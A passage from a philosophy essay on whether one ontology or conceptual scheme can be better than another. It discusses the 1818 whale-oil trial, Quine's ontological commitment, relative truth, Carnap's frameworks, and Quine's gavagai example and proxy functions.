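# Can one ontology be better than another? Conceptual relativism and incommensurable frameworks

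## What an ontology is and what it would mean to rank one

Ontology is the branch of philosophy that studies what there is. In a narrower sense, an ontology is the set of objects and kinds that exist according to a particular theory, language or model. For example, the ontology of modern physics includes electrons, and that of a medieval bestiary included unicorns. A conceptual scheme is broader than an ontology, since it is the whole system of concepts that a speaker or community uses to describe the world. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) treats a conceptual scheme as whatever organises the content of experience and makes it intelligible, in order to attack the notion.

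Schemes seem to vary between languages, periods and sciences. Twentieth-century philosophers, including Rudolf Carnap, W. V. Quine, Thomas Kuhn and Hilary Putnam, disagreed about what follows from that variation: whether people merely choose their schemes, whether the choice affects what is true, and whether anyone can say that one scheme is better than another. These questions are easy to confuse, and an example about whales is enough to separate them.

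### One word, several extensions

In December 1818 the Mayor's Court in New York City heard a dispute over three barrels of oil. The facts come from the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*. State law required inspection of all fish oil on sale and set a penalty of $25 for each uninspected barrel. Samuel Judd had bought uninspected whale oil, and the inspector James Maurice sought the penalty. Judd replied that whale oil is not fish oil. Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history at Columbia, testified for him that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". The jury took fifteen minutes to find for Maurice.

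Most English speakers of the time did call whales fish, and most today do not. The word's extension, the set of things it applies to, has changed. (Reference is the more general term for the relation between words and the things they pick out.) Such shifts are common. Sawyer points out that "meat" used to mean food in general, so its extension once included bread. The older use of "fish" could be very broad. In *Are Whales Fish?*, the philosopher of science John Dupré quotes Oliver Goldsmith, who was content to follow common speech and count limpets, tortoises and oysters as fishes along with the whale.

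Many biologists draw the line elsewhere, because they classify by descent and want each group to contain an ancestor and all of its descendants. The animals usually called fish do not form such a group, because land vertebrates descend from the same ancestor. A short note in Inference concludes that if "fish" is to name a whole branch of the tree of life, the branch has to be the jawed vertebrates, including snakes, bats and whales. On that usage, whales and humans are both fish, so Mitchill was right that a whale is no more a fish than a man.

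| What "fish" applies to | Salmon | Oyster | Sperm whale | Human being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any animal that lives in the water (older popular use) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Modern everyday English | yes | no | no | no |
| The whole branch of jawed vertebrates | yes | no | yes | yes |

A simplified version of the case has two invented languages, Old and New, which differ only in that "fish" in Old covers whales as well as everything "fish" covers in New. We can translate Old into New by replacing "fish" with "fish or whale", and New into Old by replacing "fish" with "fish other than whales". Every sentence of either language can be translated this way without changing its truth value. For example, "Some fish suckle their young", which is true in Old, becomes "Some fish or whales suckle their young", which is true in New.

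The philosopher Mark Sainsbury found a dilemma in the question of who was right in 1818. If the jurors were mistaken about whales, that is hard to reconcile with the idea that a community's use of a word fixes its meaning. If they meant something else by "fish", then they affirmed nothing that a modern speaker denies, and the courtroom dispute seems to have no substance. Phillips, in *Cetacean semantics*, replies that the court had to decide what "fish oil" meant in a statute, not whether whales are fish, and that two communities used the phrase differently. To one oil merchant, whale oil and fish oil were as different as molasses and sugar; to the general public, a whale was a fish and its oil presumably fish oil. A dispute about words can therefore have real substance (Judd stood to lose $75) without being a dispute about whales.

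That seems right about the court. It also allows for ordinary error. Anyone in 1818 who believed that whales breathe through gills was wrong in both Old and New.

### Five claims to keep apart

People who say that ontologies are "relative" may have any of these in mind:

- Difference: people use schemes that divide the world in different ways.
- Choice: which scheme to use is up to us, and the world does not force one on us.
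- Conceptual relativism: what is true, or what exists, holds only relative to a conceptual scheme.
- Untranslatability: some schemes contain claims that no sentence of another scheme can express.
- Parity: no scheme in a given group is better than the others.

The whale case supports difference and choice. Soon after the trial, the New York legislature exercised that choice by passing a new act that limited inspection to fish liver oil. Dupré argues more broadly that nothing biologists found out about whales obliged anyone to stop calling them fish. Teachers could have told children that whales are "mammalian fish", and the children would still have learned that whales are warm-blooded and bear live young. Taylor (2019), in *Whales, fish and Alaskan bears*, points out that although biologists do not classify whales as fish, it does not follow that they classify whales as non-fish, since "fish"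 is not one of their categories. Similarly, biologists do not classify *The Last Supper* as a beautiful painting, but that does not mean they classify it as ugly.

The whale case does not establish conceptual relativism. "Whales are fish" is true in Old and false in New, but the sentence makes a different claim in each language. To show that the truth about whales depends on the scheme, one would need a single claim, with its meaning held fixed, that is true relative to Old and false relative to New. The whale case contains no such claim, because the speakers agree about every animal in the sea once they specify what they mean by "fish". Conceptual relativism may still be true, but it needs a separate argument.

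The case even more clearly fails to show untranslatability, because the two-line dictionary above is a complete translation. Davidson would go further and deny that Old and New are two schemes. He holds that we don't need to speak of a second scheme if we can interpret other speakers, and that we have no grounds for doing so if we can't. He would therefore describe the whale case as one scheme with two vocabularies. The looser usage, on which any difference in concepts makes for a different scheme, is convenient for setting out the debate, but it is contested.

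Schemes can differ, and people can be free to choose among them, even if some of the schemes are bad. The whale case does look like a tie, but a third language, Calendar, shows that parity doesn't always hold. Its speakers sort sea animals by the day of the week on which they were born. Calendar differs from Old and New, and a community could choose it. Its speakers can state plenty of truths in it, and a patient translator could render all of them into English. Yet Calendar is worse for nearly every purpose, because someone who learns that an animal is a Tuesday animal learns nothing about how it breathes, what it eats or how to catch it.

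Taylor builds this separation into his definition of "kind pluralism", which holds when several classification systems group things differently, at least two of them are legitimate, and, in addition, none is the best or the objectively correct one. In his opening example, a school photographer groups the children by height and a cook groups them by diet. The cook puts two meat-eating girls in the same group, but the photographer separates them because one is short and the other tall. It would be odd to ask which grouping is correct.

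His bear example makes a more serious case for parity. The population on Alaska's "ABC" islands descends from female polar bears and male brown bears and can breed with both. Biologists who define species by interbreeding put all three in one species, while those who define species by ecological niche group the island bears with the brown bears but not the polar bears. The interbreeding definition helps explain how bears with brown fur came to carry polar-bear mitochondrial DNA, and the ecological one helps explain adaptation to a particular environment. Each is better for its own purpose, and it is hard to see what would make either better overall. Parity looks plausible here because of these details about bears and biology, and the fact that biologists have a choice of definitions would not have been enough to show it.

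### What a theory says there is

To compare ontologies, we first have to say what the ontology of a given theory is. Quine's *On What There Is* reduces the problem of ontology to the question "What is there?", but his criterion of ontological commitment addresses the more modest question of what a theory requires there to be. A theory is committed to exactly those entities that its bound variables must range over if the theory is to be true. A bound variable is the "x" in a phrase such as "there is an x such that", and it ranges over the things it can stand for. For example, "There is an x such that x is an electron" can be true only if electrons are among the values of x, so any theory that contains this sentence is committed to electrons. Quine used variables instead of names because a sentence can contain a name without committing anyone to the existence of the thing named, as "Pegasus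 does not exist" does.

The criterion depends on the word "must". Quine distrusted talk of necessity and possibility and would have preferred to do without it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* shows what goes wrong if we do. Suppose the criterion means only that every collection of actual things that makes the theory true contains at least one K. No collection of actual things makes "There is a centaur" true, so the condition holds vacuously for any K, and a theory of centaurs is committed to unicorns, electrons and everything else. To get the right answer, one has to ask what would need to exist for the theory to be true.

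By this criterion, Old and New have the same ontology. "There is a fish that suckles its young" is true in Old, and "There is a whale that suckles its young" is true in New. Both sentences require the same sea animals as values of their variables. The two languages also have the same ideology, Quine's word for the concepts that a theory can express, because each can define the other's word. They differ only in which grouping has a short word of its own.

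Whether that amounts to a difference in ontology depends on what counts as a "kind". The criterion is usually applied so liberally that any grouping counts, even the things that are not electrons. Someone who thinks that only some groupings are genuine kinds will need a stricter criterion. Other disputes are more fundamental than the whale case because they concern the objects themselves. In an example of Putnam's, one person counts three objects in a small world and another counts seven in the same world.

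The criterion also leaves open which theory to believe. It determines only what a theory says there is, and *Quine on Matters Ontological* calls it trivial for that reason. To decide what there is, Quine proposed writing the rival theories in the same logical notation, working out which is best on the evidence and on such virtues as simplicity and fruitfulness, and then accepting whatever entities that theory needs. Existence claims can thus be straightforwardly wrong, as a theory that requires centaurs is false if there are none.

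### Standards for a ranking

A ranking of concepts needs some standard other than truth. The concept *fish* is neither true nor false, because by itself it asserts nothing, unlike the sentence "Whales are fish", which is true or false when taken in a given language. Even an empty concept such as *unicorn* is not false, and we need it to say, truly, that there are no unicorns. Asking which concepts let their users state truths doesn't help either, since Calendar passes that test (Tuesday animals were born on Tuesdays).

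Philosophers who work on conceptual engineering, the assessment and improvement of concepts, have proposed several ways a concept can be defective. Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett (2020), in *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, list defects that hamper reasoning, undermine moral or political values, or hold back a field of theory, as well as defects of meaning, such as incoherence. Four standards matter most for comparing whole schemes: what a scheme can express, what it helps its users predict, how well it serves a given purpose, and how well it matches real divisions in the world.

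Expressive power clearly ranks one scheme above another when the first can state everything the second can and more. Old and New tie on this standard, but a language with no word for mammals, and no means of defining one, would rank below both, because its speakers could not state what whales share with bats. Dupré notes that "mammal" came into common speech from scientific taxonomy, so English itself once gained expressive power in this way. When each scheme can express something the other cannot, this standard gives no ranking until someone says which of the missing claims matter more.

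*Mammal* supports better predictions than *fish*. If we learn that an unfamiliar animal is a mammal, we can infer that it has a four-chambered heart and feeds its young on milk. We can infer less from learning that it is a fish. Dupré mentions tuna that keep their bodies up to 20 degrees warmer than the surrounding water, and a lungfish that gets only a tenth of its oxygen from water through its gills. This is a reason to have the concept *mammal*, but not a reason against calling whales fish, since a speaker of Old can have both words.

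In most everyday cases, which classification is better depends on what it is for. William Whewell wrote in 1840 that whales are not fish in physiology but are fish in the whale fishery, and John Stuart Mill agreed. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tariff purposes, while granting that they are botanically fruit. On Taylor's account, a classification fails if it does not serve the interest behind it or if a rival serves that interest better. Astrologers group the Sun and Moon with the planets to foretell events in human lives, but no grouping of celestial bodies does that. Doctors have traditionally sorted cancers by organ of origin, but if sorting them by molecular profile leads to better treatment, the newer system should replace the older one for that purpose.

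Taylor thinks that *fish* itself fails these tests for biologists, for modern speakers who wanted to follow biology, and for whalers, who care about whales and have no use for a category that also includes herring. His claim about biology is persuasive, but his general conclusion that everyone should drop the category goes beyond the cases he examines. He does not discuss anglers, cooks or fishmongers, who seem to have the most use for it.

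Matching real divisions is the most ambitious standard, because it would rank schemes regardless of anyone's interests. Its defenders speak of a concept's naturalness, the degree to which it fits those divisions. They might say that *mammal* is so useful for prediction because it marks a real branch of descent. Dupré is not convinced that only science can identify real divisions. He suggests that onions may be a real class of organisms, with objective features that suit them to flavouring stews, even though biologists have no reason to group them together.

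These standards can give conflicting rankings, and so can different purposes. Taylor considers a classification that serves one more purpose than its rival, but whose purposes are less important. He is inclined to say that there is then no fact about which to prefer. Someone who believes in naturalness may be able to use it to decide such a case, but others must accept rankings that hold for only one purpose at a time.

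## Whether truth depends on the framework we choose

The whale case did not support conceptual relativism, so the view needs a separate argument. Relativism about a claim p holds that p is true in one scheme, that the same claim is untrue in another, and that there is no fact about whether p is true apart from any scheme. Global relativists hold this about every claim, while local relativists hold it only about some, such as claims of taste.

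"True in scheme S" also has two weaker readings, and neither gives an interesting view. It could mean that a sentence is true when its words have the meanings that speakers of S give them, but everyone accepts that truth depends on meaning in this way. Or it could mean that people who use S believe the sentence. Then nobody could be wrong in their own scheme, and being right would be the same as thinking one is right. Putnam once argued that relativists are always committed to this result, but a relativist can consistently hold that a claim is false in S even though everyone who uses S believes it.

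### The argument from the Theaetetus

In Plato's dialogue *Theaetetus*, Socrates examines Protagoras's doctrine that man is the measure of all things, so that whatever seems true to a person is true for that person. Socrates points out that most people think Protagoras is wrong. Protagoras has to admit, by his own doctrine, that their opinion is true for them, and Socrates concludes that Protagoras has to admit that the doctrine is false. This conclusion does not seem to follow, because it drops the words "for them".

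Later philosophers restated the argument as a dilemma about whether global relativism, the claim that nothing is true absolutely, is itself true absolutely.

- If it is, then at least one claim is true absolutely, and global relativism is false.
- If it is true only in some schemes, then there are other schemes in which it is not true, and a relativist seems to have nothing to say to the people who use them.

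Only the "absolutely" answer leads directly to a contradiction. In 1997 the philosopher Steven Hales showed that deriving one from the other answer requires an extra premise: if it is true in some scheme that p is absolutely true, then p is absolutely true. Given that premise, one absolutist scheme is enough to refute relativism everywhere. But it is hard to see why a global relativist should accept this premise, since it lets what is true in one scheme determine what is true in all the others.

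Other critics argue that to assert something is to put it forward as true for everyone. If a relativist replies that she puts her view forward only as true in her own scheme, they ask whether that claim is true absolutely, and they can repeat the question forever. This regress is less damaging than it looks, because each answer is only as complicated as the question, and she needs to give another only if her critic asks again.

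Paul Boghossian gives the regress a sharper form in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006). On his reading, a relativist who says that there have been dinosaurs must mean "According to a theory we accept, there have been dinosaurs." But that is another claim of fact, so it needs the same prefix, and she ends up meaning something infinitely long that nobody could understand. The argument works against a relativist who makes the reference to a theory part of her claim, but not against one who says simply that there have been dinosaurs and holds that the truth of this claim is relative.

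### What the relativist replies concede

The easiest way for a relativist to avoid self-refutation is to retreat to local relativism, which makes truth relative only for some topics. The thesis that claims of taste are true only relative to a taste is not itself a claim of taste, so it can be true absolutely. But the local relativist concedes that some truths don't depend on any scheme, and must show, topic by topic, which truths depend on one.

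A global relativist can consistently say that her view is true only in some schemes. But she must then accept that for every claim, including each law of logic, there is some scheme in which it is not true. She also can't tell an absolutist that he is mistaken, except by the standards of her own scheme.

The relativist must explain what it is to assert something that one doesn't take to be true absolutely. MacFarlane (2005) tries to explain this in *Making sense of relative truth*. He first points out that making truth relative to something isn't enough for relativism, because orthodox philosophers of language routinely do so. They hold, uncontroversially, that the proposition that dodos are extinct in 2004 is true in the actual world and false in some other possible worlds.

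The key distinction for MacFarlane is between the context of use, in which someone utters a sentence, and the context of assessment, in which someone, perhaps a different person centuries later, judges what the speaker said. His example is "Helen was beautiful at the beginning of the Trojan War". Suppose that the sentence's truth depends on an aesthetic standard as well as on Helen, and that she meets the speaker's standard but not a later critic's.

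| View | Standard that counts | Verdict from the speaker's context | Verdict from the critic's context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutism | The one true standard | Same as the critic's | Same as the speaker's |
| Contextualism | The speaker's | True | True |
| Relativism about truth | The assessor's | True | False |

In MacFarlane's definition, a sentence is true as used in context C₁ and assessed from context C₂ exactly when the proposition it expresses in C₁ is true in the world of C₁ by the standards of the assessor in C₂. If we replace aesthetic standards with conceptual schemes, "p is true in scheme S" has a precise, nontrivial sense.

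MacFarlane's definition also helps with an objection that the philosopher of science W. H. Newton-Smith raised in 1981. He argued that a proposition is identified by the conditions under which it is true, so a sentence that is true in one community and false in another must express two different propositions. But on MacFarlane's definition, the two communities can share a rule that assigns a truth value to each combination of a world and a standard. They then share the proposition, even though they get different truth values by applying the rule with different standards.

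That still doesn't explain what we should do with such truths. MacFarlane considers the norm that one should assert only what is true as assessed from one's present context, but rejects it as an explanation because it gives no meaning to truth as assessed from any other context. He instead treats an assertion as a commitment to the truth of what one says, and in later work he ties this to retraction. Suppose a child who loves licorice calls it tasty and grows up to hate it. According to contextualism, she can stand by the remark because it was true by her childhood tastes, but according to relativism, she should take it back. So the two views differ over when speakers withdraw what they said, which we can check.

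MacFarlane defends relative truth, but his claim is modest. He needs only one sentence whose truth varies with the assessor, and he regards it as at least partly an empirical question whether English contains any. Sentences about knowledge are among his candidates. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* gives the example "Galileo knows the earth revolves around the sun", whose truth, on this view, depends on the epistemic standards of whoever is judging it. It doesn't follow that the earth's motion depends on anybody's standards. Even MacFarlane's favoured cases are contentious. Besson and Hattiangadi (2019) argue in *Assessment Sensitivity about Future Contingents, Vindication and Self-Refutation* that the view refutes itself when applied to statements about the future, even if one grants all of his assumptions.

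The definition also poses a difficulty for conceptual relativists who want to borrow it, because it requires one proposition that both parties can express. If two schemes are so different that neither can be used to state the other's claims, then no claim is true in one and false in the other. Untranslatable schemes, if there are any, would therefore make relativism about truth harder to state.

### Goodman's worlds

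Nelson Goodman went further in *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978). He starts from pairs of statements such as "The sun always moves" and "The sun never moves", which seem to conflict although each is true in some frame of reference. We could remove the apparent conflict by naming the frame each time, but Goodman replies that we would still have nothing to say about how things are apart from every frame. He thinks the same is true of descriptions in general, or "versions", including those of physicists and painters. He holds that there are many right versions with no ready-made world beneath them, and that when right versions conflict, they are true of different worlds. He doesn't think that anything goes, since a version can fail by contradicting beliefs that we won't give up or by breaking its own rules.

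The sun is a poor example for this purpose, because astronomers who use different frames agree about the distance between the earth and the sun at every moment and can convert positions from one frame to the other by arithmetic. The conflict disappears once everyone says which frame they are using, much as it did with "fish".

Goodman compared stars to constellations. The Big Dipper is a unit only because people picked out certain stars and grouped them together. He held that people made the stars in the same way, by drawing some boundaries rather than others. To the objection that stars are older than people, he replied that people made them by making a space and time that contain them.

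Boghossian agrees that people choose which descriptions to use, but he denies that the facts therefore depend on the descriptions, because there must already be something to describe. People can group stars into a constellation only if there are stars to group, and if drawing boundaries made the stars too, there must have been something to draw the boundaries on. He compares the view to cutting cookies out of dough, where the cook chooses the shapes but the cutter doesn't make the dough.

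Goodman would reply that the material is always an earlier version, because worldmaking starts from worlds already on hand. This is hard to accept for the first version any human made, which had no earlier version to rework. Goodman thought the search for a first world was best left to theology. A case in Boghossian's book also raises a problem for the idea of separate worlds. Archaeologists hold that the first Americans came from Asia across the Bering Strait, while some Native American traditions hold that their ancestors came up from a world beneath the ground. Goodman could say that each account is true of its own world, but then the accounts are about different people and never disagreed.

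I think most philosophers would say that Boghossian's objection succeeds against the claim that descriptions make everything there is. It establishes much less about what the undescribed world is like. The dough argument leaves open the possibility that there is no preferred way to divide the world into things.

### Carnap's frameworks

Rudolf Carnap belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of scientifically minded philosophers of the 1920s and 1930s. He wanted to reassure empiricists who felt guilty about using numbers and other abstract objects in science. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, Carnap (1950) proposed that anyone who wants to talk about a new kind of entity has to introduce a linguistic framework, a system of new ways of speaking governed by rules. People can then ask internal questions, about particular entities within the framework, or an external question, about the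 reality of the whole system.

Suppose a community can talk about books and tables but not about numbers. To adopt the framework of numbers, its speakers add:

- numerals, with sentences such as "There are five books on the table";
- the general term "number", so that they can say "Five is a number";
- words for properties, relations and operations, such as "prime", "greater than" and "plus";
- variables that range over numbers, as in "There is an n such that n is prime", and the usual rules of deduction.

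Carnap considered the general term and the variables the essential additions, since people can say "I have ten fingers" without treating ten as an object. He credited Quine with seeing that variables are what matter.

The speakers can now ask whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred, and they can answer without observing anything. Every composite number below 121 has a prime factor smaller than 11, and 101 is not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, so 101 is prime and the answer is yes. The proof that there are numbers is even shorter. Five is a number, so there is an n such that n is a number.

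Philosophers who have argued for centuries about whether numbers are real would protest that they are asking a harder question, one that comes before any framework is adopted. Carnap imagined a believer in numbers arguing with a nominalist, who denies that there are any abstract objects, and he could think of no possible evidence that both would accept as relevant. Until they agree on some, he concluded, theirs is a pseudo-question. In his view, the genuine question is whether to talk in terms of numbers, which is a practical decision. Adopting a framework doesn't assert anything, so it can't be true or false.

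Carnap treated physical things the same way. Historians can investigate whether King Arthur lived, but Carnap thought no investigation could bear on whether the world of things as a whole is real.

Matti Eklund's *Carnap's Metaontology* distinguishes a relativist reading of Carnap, on which truth is relative to a framework, from one on which he is only a pluralist about languages. The pluralist reading fits the numbers example better. Someone who hasn't adopted the framework does not hold that "There are numbers" is false, because her language has no such sentence. Philosophers still disagree about what a framework is. Broughton (2021) reports in *Carnapian frameworks* that Eklund takes it to be just a natural language, so that asking an internal question is just asking a question in, say, English. If Eklund is right, "true in a framework" has only the trivial sense that everyone accepts.

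### Whether the choice is subjective

The choice of a framework may be a practical decision, but it can still be a bad one. Carnap held that a framework's efficiency, fruitfulness and simplicity are matters of fact, but that they come in degrees and so can't settle a yes-or-no question about reality.

His example of coordinates in physics shows how this works. Every measurement yields a rational number, a ratio of two whole numbers, so a physicist who allowed only rational coordinates would never come into conflict with an observation. But she would have to give up ordinary geometry, in which the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 has the irrational length √2, and her physics would become much more complicated. Although no fact refutes her choice, these complications make it a worse tool for physics.

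Observations can also bear on which framework we choose. Common experience strongly suggests using three spatial coordinates but does not require them. Carnap remarked that if a ball really did leave a sealed box during a séance, it might be advisable to use four.

Once people have fixed a purpose and a way of measuring effort, the choice between frameworks is not subjective. They still have to choose the purpose and decide how much weight to give different benefits. Carnap measured efficiency as the ratio of results to the amount and complexity of the effort, which doesn't settle how to compare a framework that shortens proofs with one that is easier to learn. He accepted that people can choose their framework, but not that all frameworks are equally good. He was content to let specialists use whatever forms they found useful, and he expected the useless ones to die out.

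Any claim that one framework is simpler than another is made in some language. Physicists who argue about coordinates share plenty of vocabulary for describing results and effort, but rivals who shared less might not agree on what counts as a result.

### Truths of meaning and truths of fact

Carnap's division depends on distinguishing two kinds of truth. An analytic truth, such as "No bachelor is married", holds because of what its words mean. A synthetic truth, such as "There are brick houses on Elm Street", depends on how things are. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, analyticity appealed especially to empiricists because it seemed to explain how people can know some truths without observation. For Carnap, "There are numbers" is analytic in a language that has the number framework, while "There are electrons" needs evidence.

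Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, argued that nobody had managed to draw the line between analytic and synthetic truths. Here he did not dispute logical truths such as "No unmarried man is married", which stays true however we reinterpret "man" and "married". But "No bachelor is married" becomes a logical truth only when we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man". So we need to know what makes two expressions synonyms, and Quine examined the proposed explanations.

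Dictionary definitions can't explain what makes two expressions synonymous, because lexicographers report that speakers already use them alike. A definition creates synonymy only when someone introduces a new abbreviation.

Perhaps two expressions are synonyms if swapping them never changes the truth value of a sentence. In a language with no words like "necessarily", this test is too weak. If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pass it, although they differ in meaning. Adding "necessarily" excludes that pair, because "Necessarily, all creatures with hearts have kidneys" is false. But the test then succeeds only if "necessarily" applies only to analytic truths, so one must already understand "analytic".

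Carnap's artificial languages come with explicit rules that list their analytic sentences. Quine objected that such a list identifies the sentences without explaining what it means to call them analytic.

The remaining option is to appeal to experience and call a statement analytic if it is confirmed whatever happens. This assumes that each statement has its own set of experiences that would count for or against it, but Quine thought that experience tests our statements about the world only together. When a prediction fails, scientists can give up the theory, blame the instruments, or in an extreme case change their logic (some had proposed dropping the law that every statement is either true or false, to simplify quantum mechanics). They can keep any statement if they change enough of the others, and they could have reason to revise any of them.

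*Hilary Putnam on Meaning and Necessity* (Öberg, 2011) recounts Putnam's example from physics. In Newtonian physics, the formula for kinetic energy looked like a definition. Einstein's physics has a different formula, which counts as an empirical law. It would be artificial to divide that change into a decision about language and a discovery about energy.

### Quine's reply to Carnap

If there is no such line, Carnap can't treat questions about numbers as practical and questions about electrons as factual. Quine (1951), in *On Carnap's Views on Ontology*, agreed that ontological questions are about choosing a convenient scheme for science, provided that Carnap conceded the same about every scientific hypothesis. Choosing a language and choosing a theory are then one activity, whose parts differ only in how far they are from observation.

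Quine's second complaint was more technical. He took Carnap's distinction to rest on whether a question concerns everything that a special style of variable ranges over or only part of that range. If the letter n is reserved for numbers, "Are there numbers?" concerns the whole range and "Are there primes above a hundred?" concerns part of it. But logicians can write the same theory with one style of variable for everything. "Are there numbers?" then has the same form as "Are there black swans?", and a deep philosophical distinction shouldn't depend on a choice of notation. Quine added that Carnap could drop this distinction without loss, because his position actually depended on the analytic-synthetic one.

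Commentators still disagree about whether Carnap or Quine won the debate. Ebbs (2019), in *Carnap on Analyticity and Existence*, defends Quine's reading of Carnap, whereas Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, argues that Quine's criticisms leave Carnap's central points untouched. H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson had already replied in 1956 that people largely agree on which new sentences to call analytic, which would be strange if there were no distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences. If someone tells us that a three-year-old understands advanced logic, we don't believe it, but if they tell us that the child is an adult, we don't know what they mean.

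Putnam's compromise on the analytic-synthetic distinction seems about right. Öberg reports that Putnam accepted "All bachelors are unmarried" as analytic but thought that such truths play no significant role in science. This preserves the distinction but not Carnap's use of it, since Carnap needed it for the mathematics and logic inside scientific theories.

Willems (2024) argues that the dispute depends on how to tell one language from another. When physicists change their basic principles, have they adopted a new language or changed their minds within the old one? Both men should settle this question by asking which account of languages is more useful, and Willems thinks Carnap's is.

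Carnap and Quine disagreed about whether a framework's success is evidence that its objects exist, which matters for ranking ontologies. Carnap thought that the efficiency of talk about physical things makes it advisable to talk that way, but is not evidence that the things are real. Quine thought there was no better kind of evidence. In *Two Dogmas* he compared physical objects to Homer's gods, since people posit both to make sense of experience, and he held that physical objects are superior because they have done this better. He also believed in physical objects and not in the gods, and considered it a scientific error to believe otherwise. Davidson later charged him with keeping a third dogma, the division between a scheme and the experience it organises, but Quine's pragmatism did not lead him to say that the gods were real for Homer.

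## Quine on translation and reference

Quine's criterion for the ontology of a theory assumes that we know what the theory's words refer to. We seldom doubt this about our own theories, but a stranger's theory has to be translated first. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) concluded that the evidence could never settle much of such a translation, including which objects the stranger is talking about.

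### The linguist and the rabbit

In radical translation, a linguist works out an unknown language without a dictionary or interpreter, using only what the speakers say and do and what is happening around them. Quine admitted that nobody works in quite these conditions, because linguists can nearly always find a chain of people who each know a little of the next language.

A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and a linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. She can't test the guess just by listening. Suppose three sentences of the language really mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". The speaker volunteers one remark at a time, so she hears them on different occasions and can't tell that he would have accepted "Animal" every time he said "Rabbit". So she has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether he assents, dissents or does neither.

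To do this, she must first recognise how he says yes and no. Suppose he keeps answering "Evet" or "Yok". She repeats his remarks back to him, and if he usually replies "Evet", she takes it to mean yes. She can also answer his remarks with each word in turn and see which one leaves him calmer. If later work goes badly, she can drop the guess and start again.

The linguist must also check that the rabbit prompts the speaker's assent. He might assent all day to a sentence meaning that someone is away tracking a giraffe, whatever is in front of him. So she asks him, shows him the rabbit and asks again. If his answer changes from no to yes, seeing the rabbit changed it.

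Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence as a pair of sets, the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it and those that would prompt him to dissent. A stimulation is a pattern of light or sound at the senses, so a convincing fake rabbit can produce the same stimulation as a real one. The linguist hypothesizes that "Gavagai" has the same stimulus meaning for the speaker as "Rabbit" has for her. This is an ordinary scientific hypothesis that further tests can support or undermine.

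But the hypothesis is about a whole sentence and leaves open what the word "gavagai" applies to. It could apply to rabbits, to rabbit stages (brief segments of a rabbit's life) or to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear that is still on the rabbit. A speaker who meant any of these would assent in the same situations, because whenever a rabbit is in view, so are a stage of it and some of its parts. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part.

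The linguist might point to a rabbit's ear and then its foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. Since an ear is not a foot, a yes would rule out translating "gavagai" as "rabbit part", but only if the native expression she used means "is the same as". She must already have translated that expression to ask the question, and she can adjust its translation to suit her translation of "gavagai".

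| "Gavagai" | The linking expression | What the speaker's "yes" affirms |
|---|---|---|
| rabbit | is the same as | This rabbit is the same as that rabbit |
| undetached rabbit part | is part of the same animal as | This part and that part belong to one animal |
| rabbit stage | is a stage of the same animal as | This stage and that stage belong to one animal |

All three affirmations are true, so the speaker's answer doesn't favour any of them.

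Without guesses of this kind, the linguist can translate sentences about what is in plain view and find the words for "not", "and" and "or". A word for "not", for example, turns sentences the speaker accepts into sentences he rejects. To go further, she has to divide his utterances into words and match these with English words and constructions, including plurals and identity. Quine called these matches analytical hypotheses. Linguists usually prefer to take a short word to refer to whole rabbits, because whole animals stand out from their surroundings. Quine accepted this as a working rule but denied that it was a law about how people speak.

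### Three theses

Quine defended three claims that are easy to run together:

- Underdetermination of theory: two conflicting theories of nature can both fit every possible observation.
- Inscrutability of reference: nothing settles what individual words refer to, even when the translation of whole sentences causes no trouble.
- Indeterminacy of translation: two translation manuals can fit everything that speakers are disposed to say and still translate one foreign sentence by English sentences that are in no sense equivalent.

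Underdetermination rests on the point from *Two Dogmas* that experience tests statements only together. If scientists can always accommodate an observation in more than one way, then different overall theories may fit every possible observation. Philosophers dispute how often such theories are real rivals rather than one theory in two notations.

Quine's "gavagai" example supports the inscrutability of reference. "There is a rabbit" and "There is an undetached rabbit part" refer to different objects but are true in the same circumstances, so the example gives no reason to think that the translation of the whole sentence is indeterminate.

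Quine supported that stronger thesis by arguing that a linguist can check only a few sentences directly, and that her analytical hypotheses determine how she translates all the others. In one of his examples, a whole community firmly believes a sentence that a linguist translates as "All rabbits are men reincarnate". Another linguist could translate it quite differently and compensate elsewhere in the translation manual. Quine held that two such translations might even have opposite truth values, provided no observation would incline anyone to accept either.

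Quine gave no actual pair of translation manuals because, he said, making a second one would take as much work as the first. He later added an argument from physics. Suppose two physical theories fit all the same observations, and a linguist wants to translate a foreign physicist. She can match his observation sentences with hers, but these are compatible with both theories, so she can credit him with either. Any doubts about whether observations underdetermine theories are also doubts about this argument. Hossein Khani, in *Quine and First-Person Authority*, notes that Quine eventually treated the indeterminacy of translation as a conjecture, which seems right. The case for the inscrutability of reference is much stronger, because part of it can be proved.

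### How a proxy function works

Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls the proxy-function proof Quine's favourite argument for the inscrutability of reference. A proxy function is a one-to-one mapping that changes what terms refer to while keeping every sentence's truth value. For example, a language might have three names, "Cairo", "Paris" and "the Nile", and one predicate, "is a city", which on the usual reading applies to Cairo and Paris.

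We can now map Cairo to Paris, Paris to the Nile, and the Nile to Cairo. Each name now refers to whatever its old bearer is mapped to, so "Cairo" refers to Paris, "Paris" to the Nile, and "the Nile" to Cairo. The predicate changes in the same way. It used to apply to Cairo and Paris, so it now applies to Paris and the Nile.

| Sentence | Usual reading | Permuted reading | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
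| "Cairo is a city" | Cairo is one of Cairo and Paris | Paris is one of Paris and the Nile | True |
| "Paris is a city" | Paris is one of Cairo and Paris | The Nile is one of Paris and the Nile | True |
| "The Nile is a city" | The Nile is one of Cairo and Paris | Cairo is one of Paris and the Nile | False |

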